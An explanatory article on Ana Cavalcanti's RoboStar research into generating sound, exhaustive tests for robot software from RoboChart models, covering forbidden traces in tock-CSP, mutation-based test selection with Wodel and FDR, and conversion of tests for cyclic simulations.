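# Ana Cavalcanti's work on generating tests for robots from RoboChart models

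## What does a RoboChart model forbid, and how does that become a test?

Model-based testing produces software tests from a model, a precise description of how the software should behave. A tool can generate the tests automatically, and a mathematical proof can establish what it means for a program to pass them. Ana Cavalcanti, a computer scientist at the University of York, applies this idea to robots. Her models are diagrams in a notation called RoboChart, and each of her tests is built from a sequence of events that the diagram does not allow. If the robot's software goes through that sequence, the software is wrong.

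Cavalcanti is Professor of Software Verification at York and once held a Royal Society fellowship to work on avionics with QinetiQ (University of York, *The executive committee*). She directs RoboStar, a centre for software engineering in robotics that the university and the Royal Academy of Engineering agreed to establish in 2018 (University of York, *Software Engineering for Robotics Research Group*). RoboStar describes itself as one of the world's largest robotics research groups, with members at several British universities and in Brazil, Denmark, France, Germany and Norway. Much of the testing work belongs to RoboTest, a project she leads with Robert Hierons of the University of Sheffield. James Baxter at York and Maciej Gazda at Sheffield worked with them on the theory. Raluca Lefticaru, who was at the University of Bradford in 2019, worked on generating tests from the diagrams.

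### Why test a design that a computer can check?

A RoboChart model has a mathematical meaning, so a computer can check its properties directly, for example that the software never gets stuck. Testing is still needed because such a check covers only the model, not the robot. Nobody has an exact model of the system being tested. In *Testing for Refinement in CSP*, Cavalcanti and Marie-Claude Gaudel, who worked at the Université de Paris-Sud, write, "If it was known, testing would not be necessary".

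Differences between a robot and its model can arise at several points. Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) report in *RoboChart* that roboticists commonly make ad hoc changes to their code when they move it from a simulator to a real machine, to cope with the "reality gap" between the simulated world and the actual one. Even when the code is generated automatically from the model, Cavalcanti, Barnett and colleagues hold in *RoboStar technology* that the deployed system must be tested to confirm that the designers' assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings are true and that no errors crept in while the deployment code was being produced. Sometimes the tester has no source code and can only give the system inputs and watch what it does, which is the case Baxter, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) start from in *Testing using CSP models*.

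### The ranger robot

RoboChart is based on the state machine diagrams that roboticists already draw, in which boxes represent the software's states and arrows represent the moves between them. These diagrams usually lack a precise meaning. Miyazawa and colleagues took a small core of the state machines in UML, the standard family of diagrams in software engineering. They defined every construct mathematically and added ways to express time.

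Cavalcanti and Hierons (2026), in *Reactive model-based testing of cyclic systems*, use a small ranger robot as their example. It drives straight ahead until it meets an obstacle, turns, and drives on. The RoboChart model has three main parts:

- The *robotic platform* stands for the physical robot. It lists only what the software can see and do: one input, *obstacle*, and two operations that the software can call, *move* and *stop*.
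- A *controller* represents a unit of control software. A larger robot may have several running in parallel.
- A *state machine* inside the controller defines the behaviour. The ranger's machine has two states, Moving and Turning.

On entering Moving, the software immediately calls move(lv, 0) to drive the robot forward at speed lv without rotating. It then pauses for one time unit, written wait(1). This pause is a *time budget* that allows the robot to get going. It also reflects the designers' assumption that nothing stands directly in front of the robot at the start. After the pause, the software stays in Moving until an obstacle appears. It then resets a clock, immediately calls stop, and pauses for another unit. Next it enters Turning and calls move(0, av) to rotate the robot on the spot. It returns to Moving after one more unit, once enough time has passed on the clock for the turn.

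A *deadline* limits how much time may pass before something has to happen, whereas a budget lets time pass. The call to stop must follow the obstacle within the same time unit, so its deadline allows no time to pass.

### Events, traces and refinement

RoboTool, the group's software for drawing these diagrams, translates them into tock-CSP. CSP is a mathematical language for describing processes that interact. Its basic notion is the *event*, an interaction that takes no time. An obstacle report is an event, and so is a call to move, including its arguments. Inputs and outputs are defined relative to the robot's software, so the report is an input and the call is an output.

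Ordinary CSP records the order of events but has no clock. A. W. Roscoe proposed a special event, *tock*, to mark the passing of one time unit, so that existing CSP tools could reason about time, as Baxter, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti recount in *Sound reasoning in tock-CSP* (2021). Because the passing of time is an event, a process can refuse it. No real program can stop time, but the refusal is a way to specify a deadline. In the paper's example, a robot controller must halt within *s* time units of seeing an obstacle, so the process permits up to *s* tocks and then refuses any more until the halt occurs.

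A *trace* is a finite sequence of events, tocks included. Writing *move* for the straight-ahead call move(lv, 0), one trace of the ranger is

⟨move, tock, obstacle, stop⟩

and another is the same sequence with forty tocks in place of one, since the ranger may drive for a long time before it meets anything. The model determines a set of traces, usually an infinite one. It forbids every sequence outside that set.

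This gives a simple definition of correctness. A process Q *refines* a process P, in the sense of traces, when

traces(Q) ⊆ traces(P),

so that Q never does anything that P does not allow. Q may do less. When both processes are written down, the model checker FDR can test this inclusion automatically, and if the inclusion fails FDR returns a counterexample: a trace of Q that P forbids. FDR cannot examine a physical robot, because it needs a model on both sides. In the testing work its job is to find forbidden traces, and people or programs then try them on the robot.

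Requiring only that a robot never does anything wrong is a weak demand because, as Cavalcanti and Gaudel point out, a process that does nothing refines every other process. Including time in the model partly solves this problem. A ranger that sits still after being switched on lets a tock pass when the model requires an immediate call to move, which produces a forbidden trace.

### One test, worked through

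Take the forbidden trace that Cavalcanti and Hierons use:

⟨move, tock, obstacle, move⟩

In one forbidden trace, the robot sets off, one time unit passes, an obstacle appears, and the robot drives straight ahead again. Only the last event is wrong, because the robot has to stop first. To turn this trace into a test, the tester tries to bring the software to the point just before that event by supplying the trace's inputs and checking that the outputs and the passing of time match it. The tester then watches for the forbidden event.

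| Step | What the tester does | Verdict if the run gets no further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits for the software to call move | Inconclusive |
| 2 | Watches one time unit go by with no output | Inconclusive |
| 3 | Reports an obstacle | Inconclusive |
| 4 | Watches for a second call to move | Pass |
| 5 | Sees the second call | Fail |

A test run is *inconclusive* if the software never reaches the point just before the forbidden event. If it does reach that point, the run is a *fail* if the forbidden event follows and a *pass* if it does not.

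Baxter and colleagues write the test itself as a tock-CSP process with three extra events, *inc*, *pass* and *fail*. Leaving out some detail, the ranger's test is:

```
inc → move → inc → (one time unit, no output) → inc → obstacle → pass → move → fail
```

The test runs in parallel with the system, and the last verdict event before everything halts is the result. Each early step is preceded by inc so that the verdict is inconclusive if the step never happens. Time steps work differently because a tester cannot perform a tock as it can report an obstacle. Instead, the test accepts any output during that time unit. If an output arrives, the run ends as inconclusive; otherwise, a timeout moves the test on.

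A correct ranger calls stop after the obstacle report. The test then accepts only move, so no further interaction is possible and the ranger passes. A ranger that responds to the obstacle by re-entering Moving calls move(lv, 0) and fails.

Now suppose the software skips the stop and begins to turn at once. That is a fault, but the ranger passes the test. The software has called move(0, av), and because the arguments are part of the event, this is a different event from the one the test checks for. Catching this fault takes another test, built from the trace that ends in move(0, av). Or suppose the software calls stop during the first time unit, with no obstacle in sight. The model forbids that too, but the original test is inconclusive, and catching the fault takes the test built from ⟨move, stop⟩. Each test checks for one wrong event at one point, so a pass or an inconclusive result doesn't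 rule out other faults.

The forbidden event can also be a tock. Since the ranger must stop at once, the model forbids

⟨move, tock, obstacle, tock⟩.

The test for this trace proceeds as before up to the obstacle. The verdict is then a pass if the software produces any output before the time unit ends, and a fail if it doesn't, because the ranger has missed its deadline. A looser deadline allows more tocks before the forbidden one. If the software has one time unit in which to react, the second tock is forbidden.

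A deadline on an input is better read as a condition on the robot's surroundings than as a requirement on its software. Baxter and colleagues give the example of a rescue drone whose model requires the input *found*, the report of a target, within one time unit, so ⟨tock, tock⟩ is forbidden. They show that a version of the drone without the deadline fails the test. But the test lets two time units pass and never supplies the report, so any real drone that waits quietly for one would also fail.

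Some faults produce no forbidden sequence of events. For example, a ranger's software might never accept an obstacle report. It calls move and then keeps driving as time passes, which the model allows indefinitely, and every test that needs to report an obstacle is inconclusive. To catch such faults, the theory of Baxter and colleagues also records *refusals*, the sets of events that a process does not accept at a given moment. The ranger's model does not permit it to refuse an obstacle report after the first time unit. The corresponding test reverses the order of the verdicts. It brings the software to that point, records a fail verdict, and then offers the report while also monitoring outputs. If the software accepts the report, the verdict changes to pass. Cavalcanti and Hierons use only traces of events and time in their 2026 paper, so this faulty ranger would count as correct there.

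### Where the construction comes from

Cavalcanti and Hierons credit the idea of testing for forbidden traces to Matthew Hennessy's 1988 book *Algebraic Theory of Processes*. Cavalcanti and Gaudel brought it to CSP in 2007 by applying a general theory of formal testing that Gaudel had developed with others. Their tests already had the form shown above, with an allowed trace, a forbidden next event, and three verdict events. They took the idea of pairing the trace with a forbidden event from earlier work by Jan Peleska and Michael Siegel.

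That theory treated all events alike. In CSP an event happens only when both sides agree to it, which poorly describes an experiment on a robot. The tester decides when to report an obstacle (an input), and the robot decides when to move (an output), even if the tester would not agree to it. In *Inputs and outputs in CSP*, Cavalcanti, Hierons and Nogueira (2020) rebuilt the theory to distinguish inputs from outputs.

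Baxter and colleagues added time in 2023. Earlier theories had one simple kind of test for traces and a separate kind for deadlocks, but the simple kind no longer works with a clock. A tock of the clock is not an interaction with the system, and in Baxter and colleagues' model it can occur only when the system has no output or internal step left to perform. Observing a tock therefore also shows that the system is refusing to produce any output. They use a single kind of test that covers events, time and refusals, with tests for traces alone as a special case.

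### What the theory proves, and what it takes for granted

Baxter and colleagues' central theorem is that, for any trace ρ and any process Q, Q can fail the test built from ρ exactly when ρ is a trace of Q. This holds however ρ was found, so any method for finding forbidden traces can supply the tests.

From this they prove that a process Q fails to refine a model P if and only if Q fails at least one test in a particular collection. The collection has one test for each *minimal* forbidden trace of P, meaning a forbidden trace that becomes allowed if its last event is removed. The collection is therefore *sound*, because a correct system never fails a test, and *exhaustive*, because every faulty system fails at least one. To see why the result holds, suppose Q does not refine P. Then Q has a trace that P forbids, and cutting that trace off just after it first goes wrong gives a minimal forbidden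 trace, which has a test in the collection. Conversely, if Q fails a test, it has a forbidden trace and so does not refine P. Tests for longer forbidden traces are unnecessary. If the system fails the test for the shorter trace, its fault is already known, and if it passes, the longer test can only stop at the same place and be inconclusive.

All of this concerns processes, and a robot is not a process. Three assumptions carry the result across.

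The system must behave like some tock-CSP process, but nobody has to know which one or write it down. Most theories of model-based testing rely on a similar assumption. Cavalcanti and Gaudel note that, under this assumption, anything the model treats as a single instantaneous event must also look like one in the real system, and that ensuring this may take extra wrapper code or separate checks.

The system must also never *diverge*, that is, run forever on internal steps without any visible event. From outside, a diverging program looks the same as one that is stuck, so testers treat it as stuck and the test results show it that way.

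The remaining assumption, and the hardest to accept for a machine with motors and sensors, is that although a system may behave differently on different runs of the same test, some number *k* of runs will reveal everything it can do in that test. Baxter and colleagues suggest that the choice of *k* might be based on knowledge of the domain, on how critical the system is, or on probabilistic arguments. Cavalcanti and Gaudel pointed out in 2007 that a nondeterministic choice in CSP is completely arbitrary, with no guarantee that both options ever occur, so no *k* is large enough for a system that is nondeterministic in that sense. The assumption therefore requires the variation to have a cause that the repetitions will exercise. Their example is a program that behaves one way when the system clock shows an even time and another way when it shows an odd one. Someone who knows this, and knows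 how fast the program runs, may be able to conclude that sixty runs within a minute will show both behaviours.

The theorem relies on this assumption more for a pass than for a failure. One failed run is enough to reject the system, however many runs it passed before, but a pass is conclusive only after all *k* runs, and only if *k* was large enough.

There is a more practical obstacle to using the exhaustive collection, which is that it is usually infinite. The ranger shows why. It may drive for any length of time before it meets an obstacle, so the model forbids

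⟨move, tock, obstacle, move⟩,
⟨move, tock, tock, obstacle, move⟩,
⟨move, tock, tock, tock, obstacle, move⟩

and so on without end. Each of these is minimal, and none is redundant in principle, because a faulty ranger might stop properly for the first thousand time units and not afterwards. Any model that can go round a loop for ever produces the same effect, even without a clock. Cavalcanti and Gaudel's example is a counter that moves up and down between 0 and 2.

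A tester therefore has to choose a finite part of the collection, and every choice adds an assumption about where faults are likely to be. The crudest choice is to run all tests up to a certain length. Cavalcanti and Gaudel warn against relying on this, citing cases in which other researchers found that tests limited by length missed important faults. RoboTool can select tests by length, but it also offers a method that starts from faults deliberately introduced into the model.

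## How do deliberate errors in the model select the tests?

Programmers normally use deliberate errors to find out how good their tests are. They make many copies of a program, each with a small change such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and run the same tests on every copy. Each copy is a *mutant*, and the tests *kill* it if at least one test fails. The share of mutants killed is the *mutation score*. A low score suggests the tests would miss real mistakes too.

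Cavalcanti's group uses mutants, versions of the RoboChart model with deliberate errors, to create tests rather than to grade existing ones. For each error, the tools look for a test that would reveal it. *Testing Robots using CSP*, by Cavalcanti, Baxter and colleagues (2019), describes the method. *Formal mutation testing for Circus*, by Alberto, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2016), describes a forerunner that generated tests from models in Circus, an extension of CSP with richer data.

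Hierons, Gazda and colleagues (2021), in *Mutation Testing for RoboChart*, describe the resulting tests as "guaranteed to find certain faults". Hierons and Lefticaru (2019) explain in *Systematic Software Testing for Robotics* that a system that passes the tests cannot be one of the mutants they kill. It may still have other faults. However, each test can also catch faults that nobody planted, because any system that can perform the test's forbidden trace can fail it.

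### From the diagram to a forbidden trace

RoboTool first exports the model to Wodel, a general-purpose tool for mutating models. Wodel has no built-in knowledge of RoboChart, and other researchers have used it to generate exercises for students and to mutate security policies. The user supplies a description of the notation and a list of *mutation operators*, which are short rules for making one kind of change. One of them is:

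```
retype one EntryAction as DuringAction
```

The software must finish an entry action when it enters a state, but leaving the state can interrupt a during action. Other operators delete a transition, redirect it to a different state, remove a statement or replace one comparison with another. Wodel chooses at random where in the model to apply each operator. RoboStar's *RoboTool manual* warns users not to mutate the robotic platform, because that would change the inputs and outputs on which the comparison with the original model depends.

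Some changes produce a diagram that breaks RoboChart's rules. For example, an operator that gives a transition a new trigger may pick an event that the software only sends, so the diagram treats an output as an input. Cavalcanti and colleagues wrote most of the rules in a form that Wodel can check, and Wodel discards the mutants that break them. A few rules are too difficult to check this way. One requires the conditions on the arrows leaving a branching point to cover every possible case, which in general only a theorem prover can establish.

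RoboTool translates each remaining mutant M into tock-CSP, and FDR checks whether M refines the original model P:

- If it does, so that traces(M) ⊆ traces(P), the mutant yields no test.
- Otherwise, FDR returns a trace of M that P forbids. Because FDR returns a shortest one, only its last event is wrong. The trace is therefore minimal and belongs to the exhaustive collection described earlier, so the test built from it is sound.

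### Two errors in a rescue drone

Cavalcanti and colleagues tried the method on a drone that carries relief, such as water, to a person in need. When someone switches the drone on, its software signals takeoff, waits one time unit and calls move. When the camera reports the target, the software signals the drone to land and waits two time units for the delivery. The drone then takes off again, turns back and flies home.

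Nine mutation operators produced 58 valid mutants of this model. Twelve of the mutants came from changing the state in which a transition starts, and three from deleting a state. Five of the 58 refined the original model, so they were useless for generating tests. The other 53 each gave a forbidden trace.

In one mutant, Wodel applied the operator shown above to the delivery wait. The wait had been an entry action, so the drone had to stay on the ground until it was over. As a during action it can be interrupted, and since nothing else holds the software in that state, it may leave at once. FDR returned this trace, shown here without the event that marks the end of the move call:

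⟨switchOn, takeoff, tock, move, found, land, takeoff⟩

The drone lands and immediately takes off again, before anyone can receive the relief.

Another mutant lacks two of the actions that should follow the delivery, the signal to take off and the call to move. It keeps the wait for the drone to rise and the call to turn back. The trace is

⟨switchOn, takeoff, tock, move, found, land, tock, tock, tock, turnBack⟩

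Here the drone tries to turn while still on the ground, which Cavalcanti and colleagues note may damage it. Two of the three tocks are the time units for delivery, and the third is the unit for a takeoff that never happened. None of the tocks is forbidden, so in this model a late takeoff is not an error in itself, but turning before takeoff is.

This mutant contains two errors, but FDR returns only one trace, which shows only the missing takeoff. A drone that took off and turned but never started for home would pass the test. Detecting that fault requires a mutant that omits only the call to move.

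### A balancing robot, and 267 mutants that gave no new test

In *RoboStar demonstrator*, Baxter and Cavalcanti applied the method to a small two-wheeled robot that balances like a Segway. Every five milliseconds, its software reads the robot's tilt, calculates corrections for angle, speed and rotation, and sets the speeds of the two motors. Baxter and Cavalcanti wrote their model to follow the C++ code supplied with the robot.

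This robot shows why mutants can be more useful than a limit on trace length. In the model, the software recalculates the speed correction only on every fourth pass through the loop, and each pass takes five time units. A fault in that calculation therefore appears only in a long trace. Given a mutant with such a fault, FDR directly finds a trace that shows it. A list of all forbidden traces up to that length would include a great many combinations of sensor readings.

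Baxter and Cavalcanti started with 39 operators that Lefticaru had developed for a robot that cleans solar panels. They removed three that could never produce a valid mutant and had Wodel generate ten mutants with each of the other 36. The 360 mutants turned out as follows:

| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Blank, because RoboTool could not read the file | 18 |
| Invalid under RoboChart's rules | 19 |
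| Refined the original, so no trace | 212 |
| Gave a trace that another mutant had already given | 18 |
| Gave a new trace, and so a test | 93 |

About a quarter of the mutants produced a distinct test, and all 93 tests came from 17 of the operators.

Most of the waste occurs because the operators cover the whole RoboChart notation, while any one model uses only part of it. For example, the Segway model has no true-or-false constants, so an operator that changes true to false has nothing to change. Fourteen operators were inapplicable for this reason, and they account for 140 of the 212 mutants that refined the original.

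Many of the remaining changes made no difference to what the software does. Swapping the two sides of an addition, for example, leaves the sum the same. One operator replaced whole numbers with random ones, and in six cases the new number was the same as the old one. Two mutants turned a multiplication into a division, but the result did not change because the constant was 1, and a different constant would have let both mutants produce tests.

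The blank files came from a bug in Wodel, which Baxter and Cavalcanti reported to its maintainers. Ten of the 19 invalid mutants came from an operator that deletes a state machine from a controller. A controller must have at least one, and the Segway's has only one. Wodel cannot count state machines, so they could not restrict the operator to controllers with more than one. The duplicates arose partly because Wodel sometimes made the same random choice twice, and partly because different operators can have the same effect.

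The tools discard useless mutants automatically, so their main drawback is the computing time they take. FDR still has to check every valid mutant, including exact copies of the original. Baxter and Cavalcanti suggest that RoboTool could first compare the text of each mutant with the original and skip the copies.

#### Why the timing operators produced nothing

Three of the operators change the model's timing, and none of their 30 mutants produced a test. One operator deletes a wait. Most waits in the Segway model are time budgets, which let a calculation take any time from zero up to a limit. Deleting the wait makes the calculation take no time, which the model already allows. The only wait of fixed length is the delay at startup, and Wodel never picked it in ten random choices. The other two operators change conditions on how long the software has been in a state. The Segway model has no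 such conditions. It measures time with clocks, and none of the operators were for clocks.

A calculation that overruns its budget would be a more serious timing fault, but none of the operators introduces one. The budgets' upper limits are named constants, and the operator that changes numbers works only on those written directly into the model.

The suite does include some tests of timing, because other operators can affect timing indirectly. One mutant with a reversed comparison gets stuck, so only time passes, and its forbidden trace ends in a tock.

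#### A useless mutant that revealed something

One operator deletes a connection between the software and the platform, which ought to change the robot's behaviour. Seven of its ten mutants did produce new traces. The other three all lacked the connection for *gyroY*, an event that carries the robot's rate of rotation about one axis. FDR found no forbidden behaviour in them because the software never uses that reading. Baxter and Cavalcanti had already checked many properties of the model without noticing the unused event, and they concluded that useless mutants can be worth examining.

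#### The price of realistic numbers

FDR explores the states a model can reach, so the model's numbers have to stay small. The real Segway code multiplies its sensor readings by five constants, including 100, 5.2 and 0.25. Baxter and Cavalcanti set all five to 1 when generating their tests. They also tried values closer to the real proportions (10, 1, 2, 1 and 2), which meant widening the range of whole numbers to between −10 and 10. Each check then took several hours and several hundred gigabytes of memory.

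In the main experiment, 323 mutants were valid and needed a check. At three hours each, checking them one after another would take about 40 days. The constants that make checking faster also make the motor speeds in the resulting tests differ from those the real robot's code would calculate. Baxter and Cavalcanti say that the constants should ideally match those of the simulation or robot on which the tests will run.

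### Tests that could not happen in the real world

In both of the drone's traces, the camera reports the target as soon as the drone starts to move, because FDR returns the shortest counterexample and the shortest flight takes no time. The RoboChart model allows this because it describes only the software, which must be ready for a report at any moment, and not where the target is.

A tester who can feed events directly to the software can still run such a test, and a failure would reveal a real fault. But the test is useless with a drone that has to fly to its target.

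The group's answer is RoboWorld, a restricted form of English for stating assumptions about a robot's surroundings. In *RoboWorld*, Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) tried it on a version of the rescue drone. They state that the drone starts at a place called the origin and that the target is at least one metre away. They also link each event to the physical world, so that *found* can occur only when the drone is in the right position relative to the target. A tool turns these sentences into a mathematical model, and FDR can check a simplified version of it to see whether a given trace could happen in any environment that fits the assumptions.

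The mutants of this drone had produced 21 distinct traces. The check ruled out 13 of them because in each the drone found its target before leaving the origin. That left only eight tests, so Baxter and colleagues devised a way to replace the lost tests.

Suppose *u* is the part of an impossible trace up to the point where it becomes impossible, such as the early *found*. The method adds *u*, followed by anything at all, to what the original model allows. FDR then checks each mutant M again with a new question:

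traces(M) ⊆ traces(P) ∪ {*u* followed by any sequence}

FDR can no longer return any trace that begins with *u*, so it has to find another way to show the mutant's error. If the method allowed *u* but not its continuations, FDR could return the same impossible trace with an extra tock at the end. If it excluded only the complete trace, FDR could insert a tock after the early *found* and return an equally impossible trace.

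One of the original impossible traces was

⟨takeoff, tock, move, found, tock, tock, takeoff⟩

in which the drone takes off for a second time without having landed. The second round produced a realistic version of it:

⟨takeoff, tock, move, tock, found, tock, tock, takeoff⟩

The extra tock gives the drone time to reach the target. The second round added eight realistic traces and a third added three more, for a total of 19. Each round also produced new impossible traces. In nine cases, FDR had only added a tock to the start of an old one.

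This method depends on the written assumptions being true. The assumptions tie *found* to the drone's position, so they rule out a camera that wrongly reports a target at the start. The method would discard as impossible any test of how the software responds to that mistake, although a real camera might make it. The simplified model that FDR checks also becomes too large as the environment grows. In 2023, Baxter and colleagues were working on a version for CORA, a model checker designed for systems with continuous movement.

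### Do the planted errors resemble real ones?

The method selects useful tests only if the errors that Wodel inserts resemble those people make. The group mutates the diagram rather than the CSP generated from it because, according to Hierons and Lefticaru, this "should more appropriately capture likely faults". That expectation is reasonable, but neither the 2019 drone study nor the Segway study compares the mutants with a record of real faults.

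The Segway work includes one real mistake. In one version of the model, Baxter and Cavalcanti accidentally swapped the connections for the left and right wheel speeds, which they discovered when they checked the order of the two readings. None of the 36 operators swaps connections, but one deletes readings. A mutant without the left reading would go straight to the right one, and the resulting forbidden trace would also catch software with the swapped connections, because that software takes the right reading first. A planted error can therefore expose a real one that it does not closely resemble, although a single example is little evidence of how often this happens.

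Gonçalves dos Santos, Hallé and Petrillo (2025), in *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems*, plant errors in the robot's program rather than in a model, and use them for the traditional purpose of grading tests. They argue that the usual mutation operators work badly on robot programs, because these contain little arithmetic to change and many of their commands are text. Changing "pick" to "pic" just produces a command the robot rejects. Turning an arm by 91 degrees instead of 90 may make no difference, and lifting a box slightly higher may be physically impossible.

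Their own operators introduce errors that a robot programmer or a faulty sensor might plausibly cause. The robot turns right instead of left, skips a command or carries it out twice, or receives a position reading with the wrong sign or with random noise. They tried 26 such mutants on a simulated arm that picks up boxes and sorts them by colour, and ran the tests on each mutant five times. The paper's text gives mutation scores of 77% to 81%, but its table of the five rounds gives 85% to 92%.

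Comparing their work with the RoboChart method, Gonçalves dos Santos and colleagues point out that the RoboChart tools create a test for each error they can expose. A program mutant that survives shows only that the tests have a gap, and someone still has to write the missing test. But program mutants can include sensor noise, which has no direct counterpart in the RoboChart method. There, a noisy reading is just another input, and if the model accepts any reading at that point, the noise alone cannot produce a forbidden trace.

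Gonçalves dos Santos and colleagues cite earlier studies of ordinary software that found mutants to be good stand-ins for real faults. They did not investigate whether tests with higher mutation scores find more real faults in robots.

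## Can the tests be run on simulations and on real robots?

The tests described so far suit software that reacts to each event as it happens. Robot simulations usually run in cycles instead. At the start of each cycle, the program reads all its inputs, calculates, and writes its outputs, then waits for the next one. Programs on real robots often work this way too.

The ranger's test, for example, begins by waiting for the software to call move, but a simulated ranger produces no output until it has read its obstacle sensor. If the tester supplies no reading, the run stops there, and the verdict is always inconclusive. In their 2026 paper, Cavalcanti and Hierons set out to convert such tests into ones that work on cyclic programs.

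### From events to readings

The group has a second diagram notation, RoboSim, for cyclic software. A RoboSim model fixes the length of the cycle, called the *period*, and represents each input event by a value that is true or false in each cycle. Its traces contain events such as read.obstacle.true, read.obstacle.false and write.move. In the RoboSim version of the ranger, the period is one time unit. The software reads the obstacle sensor in every cycle but uses the reading only while the ranger is driving, not while it is turning.

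A cyclic program also cannot notice anything that happens between readings. The RoboChart ranger must stop as soon as an obstacle appears, so a direct comparison would count almost any simulation as wrong. Cavalcanti and Hierons therefore assume that events happen only at the moments when the simulation reads its inputs. They combine the RoboChart model RC with this assumption and a few other rules of cyclic software, and call the result Cyclic(RC, p), where p is the period. A simulation S is correct if

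traces(S) ⊆ traces(Cyclic(RC, p)).

Under the other rules, a simulation reads every input before it writes any output. It may use the inputs in any order or ignore them, and it writes each output at most once per cycle. A design that needs the same input twice before any time passes, for example, cannot work under these rules. A model checker can detect such designs in advance by checking whether Cyclic(RC, p) ever gets stuck.

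The assumption about timing is harmless in a simulator, where the tester chooses when obstacles appear. On a real robot, a signal could start and end between two readings, and none of the converted tests would detect it.

Testers can use the method without writing a RoboSim model. It also applies to handwritten simulations, provided that they behave like some RoboSim model. A tester who has a RoboSim model could generate tests from it directly, but Cavalcanti and Hierons (2023), in *Challenges in testing of cyclic systems*, chose to start from RoboChart because its models resemble the diagrams roboticists already draw and a tester can then explain a failure in terms of the original design.

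### Converting a forbidden trace

Many forbidden traces of a RoboChart model are useless for a simulation, because the tests built from them can only pass or be inconclusive. A useful trace has to meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output-constraining | The last event is an output or a tock | A tester cannot see whether a simulation has used an input, only what it does next |
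| p-compliant | The number of tocks in a row is a multiple of the period, except at the end of the trace | A simulation with a period of two cannot read an input after one time unit |
| Output-cyclic | No output occurs twice in a cycle | A simulation cannot write the same output twice in a cycle |
| Input-cyclic | No input occurs twice in a cycle | A simulation reads each input only once per cycle |

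The exception for tocks at the end exists because of deadlines, where the forbidden event is itself a tock. A test must be able to check for that tock even when the number of tocks is not a multiple of the period.

To convert a useful trace, a tool cuts it into cycles. In each cycle it first lists the inputs that occur in the trace, with the value true. It then adds all the other inputs with the value false, followed by the outputs and tocks in their original order. For a period of one time unit, the ranger's forbidden trace

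⟨move, tock, obstacle, move⟩

becomes

⟨read.obstacle.false, write.move, tock, read.obstacle.true, write.move⟩.

The tester now reports a clear path in the first cycle, and the ranger should set off. In the second cycle the tester reports an obstacle, and the ranger fails the test if it calls move again. With a period of two, this trace would be useless, and the tester would need the version in which two time units pass before the obstacle appears.

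### Correct simulations that fail

In their 2023 paper, Cavalcanti and Hierons ask of any fault a test finds, "is it a problem in the robotic system or in the test?" Under the group's earlier theory for reactive software, a correct system never fails a test, so a failure means the problem is in the system. Conversion breaks that guarantee, as an example in Cavalcanti and Hierons's 2026 paper shows.

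Take a model with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and one output, *x*. If *a* arrives first, the software waits for *b* and then does nothing more. If *b* arrives first, the software outputs *x*. The model therefore forbids ⟨a, b, x⟩, which converts to

⟨read.a.true, read.b.true, write.x⟩.

A simulation that receives inputs *a* and *b* in the same cycle may ignore *a*, respond to *b* and write *x*. This is correct for a cyclic program, but it fails the test. The order of inputs can cause the same problem. If a model allows *x* after *a* and then *b*, but not after *b* and then *a*, a simulation that reads both at once cannot tell which came first.

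Cavalcanti and Hierons remove these tests with an algorithm that works on the original trace before conversion. For each cycle, it lists every version of that cycle's part of the trace that keeps the outputs in order but may move or omit inputs. It then joins the versions across cycles in every combination and checks whether the RoboChart model allows any of the results. If it does, a correct simulation could fail the test, so the algorithm discards the trace. For example, one version of ⟨a, b, x⟩ is ⟨b, x⟩, which the model allows, so the algorithm discards ⟨a, b, x⟩.

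Their soundness theorem shows that, among traces that fit the simulation's cycles, the algorithm finds an allowed version if and only if Cyclic(RC, p) allows the converted trace. Every remaining test is therefore sound, and the algorithm discards only traces whose converted form a correct simulation could perform.

The check takes a lot of computation because the number of versions grows quickly. A cycle with two inputs and one output has 11 versions, and a cycle with five inputs and one output has 1,631. Two such cycles in a row give more than 2.6 million combinations. Cavalcanti and Hierons suggest converting and running all the tests first, then applying the algorithm only to those that fail. Tests that pass need no further check, and the extra runs still exercise the simulation.

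#### What the filter does to the ranger's tests

The ranger's converted test is kept. Its first cycle contains no input, so only the second cycle can vary. There, the obstacle can come before the second call to move, come after it, or be missing. The model forbids all three, because a ranger that is already driving never calls move again without stopping first.

The test of the ranger's deadline does not survive. It comes from the forbidden trace

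⟨move, tock, obstacle, tock⟩.

Cavalcanti and Hierons use this trace as an example of conversion. But leaving out the obstacle gives ⟨move, tock, tock⟩, which is how the ranger normally behaves on an empty floor, so the algorithm discards the trace. A simulated ranger that read every obstacle report and kept driving would fail none of the remaining tests.

This happens because a tester who sees only inputs, outputs and time cannot tell whether the software accepted the report and missed its deadline or ignored the report, as a cyclic program may do. This is a serious gap for a robot whose main task is to avoid obstacles. The shortcut helps a little, since the tester sees the ranger drive on before the algorithm dismisses the failure.

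### How many tests are enough?

For reactive software, it is enough to test the minimal forbidden traces, in which only the last event is wrong. Cavalcanti and Hierons show that this is not enough for a simulation.

Suppose the software in the example with *a* and *b* has a second output, *y*, which the model never allows. A faulty simulation writes *x* and then *y* when both inputs arrive together, and otherwise behaves correctly. The trace ⟨a, b, x, y⟩ exposes the fault, but it is not minimal, because the model already forbids ⟨a, b, x⟩. The algorithm rightly discards ⟨a, b, x⟩, and the faulty simulation passes the tests for all the other minimal traces.

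The result matters for the mutation method because FDR always returns minimal traces. For a mutant with exactly this fault, FDR would return ⟨a, b, x⟩, which the algorithm would discard. Finding the longer trace would take an additional step.

The completeness theorem therefore starts from all forbidden traces that fit the simulation's cycles, whether or not they are minimal. After the algorithm has removed the unsound ones, every incorrect simulation with period p fails at least one of the remaining tests. The proof relies on a simulation reading all its inputs in every cycle. If a simulation does something that Cyclic(RC, p) forbids, its trace is the converted form of some RoboChart trace, apart from the order of the readings. By the soundness theorem, the algorithm keeps that trace.

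This collection is usually infinite, so it is complete only in the limit. A tester who keeps applying the tests to a faulty simulation will eventually see a failure, but no number of passes shows that the simulation is correct. Cavalcanti and Hierons say that in practice a tester might limit the length of the traces. They leave open how to measure how much of a simulation a finite set of tests covers. They note that a practical tool should take the four conditions into account when it generates traces, or it may be left with too few useful ones.

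### Turning traces into running tests

A converted trace is still only a list of events, and someone needs a program that carries it out on the simulation.

*rtcg*, one of RoboStar's tools, generates such programs in C. It reads a file with one forbidden trace per line, turns the traces into tests with verdicts, turns the tests into state machines, and uses those to fill in code templates. The tool comes with an example that produces code for ROS, a widely used software layer that lets the parts of a robot's software exchange messages. Its documentation describes it as a prototype not ready for production use. A note from May 2023 says that development may be intermittent because the main developer no longer works on the project.

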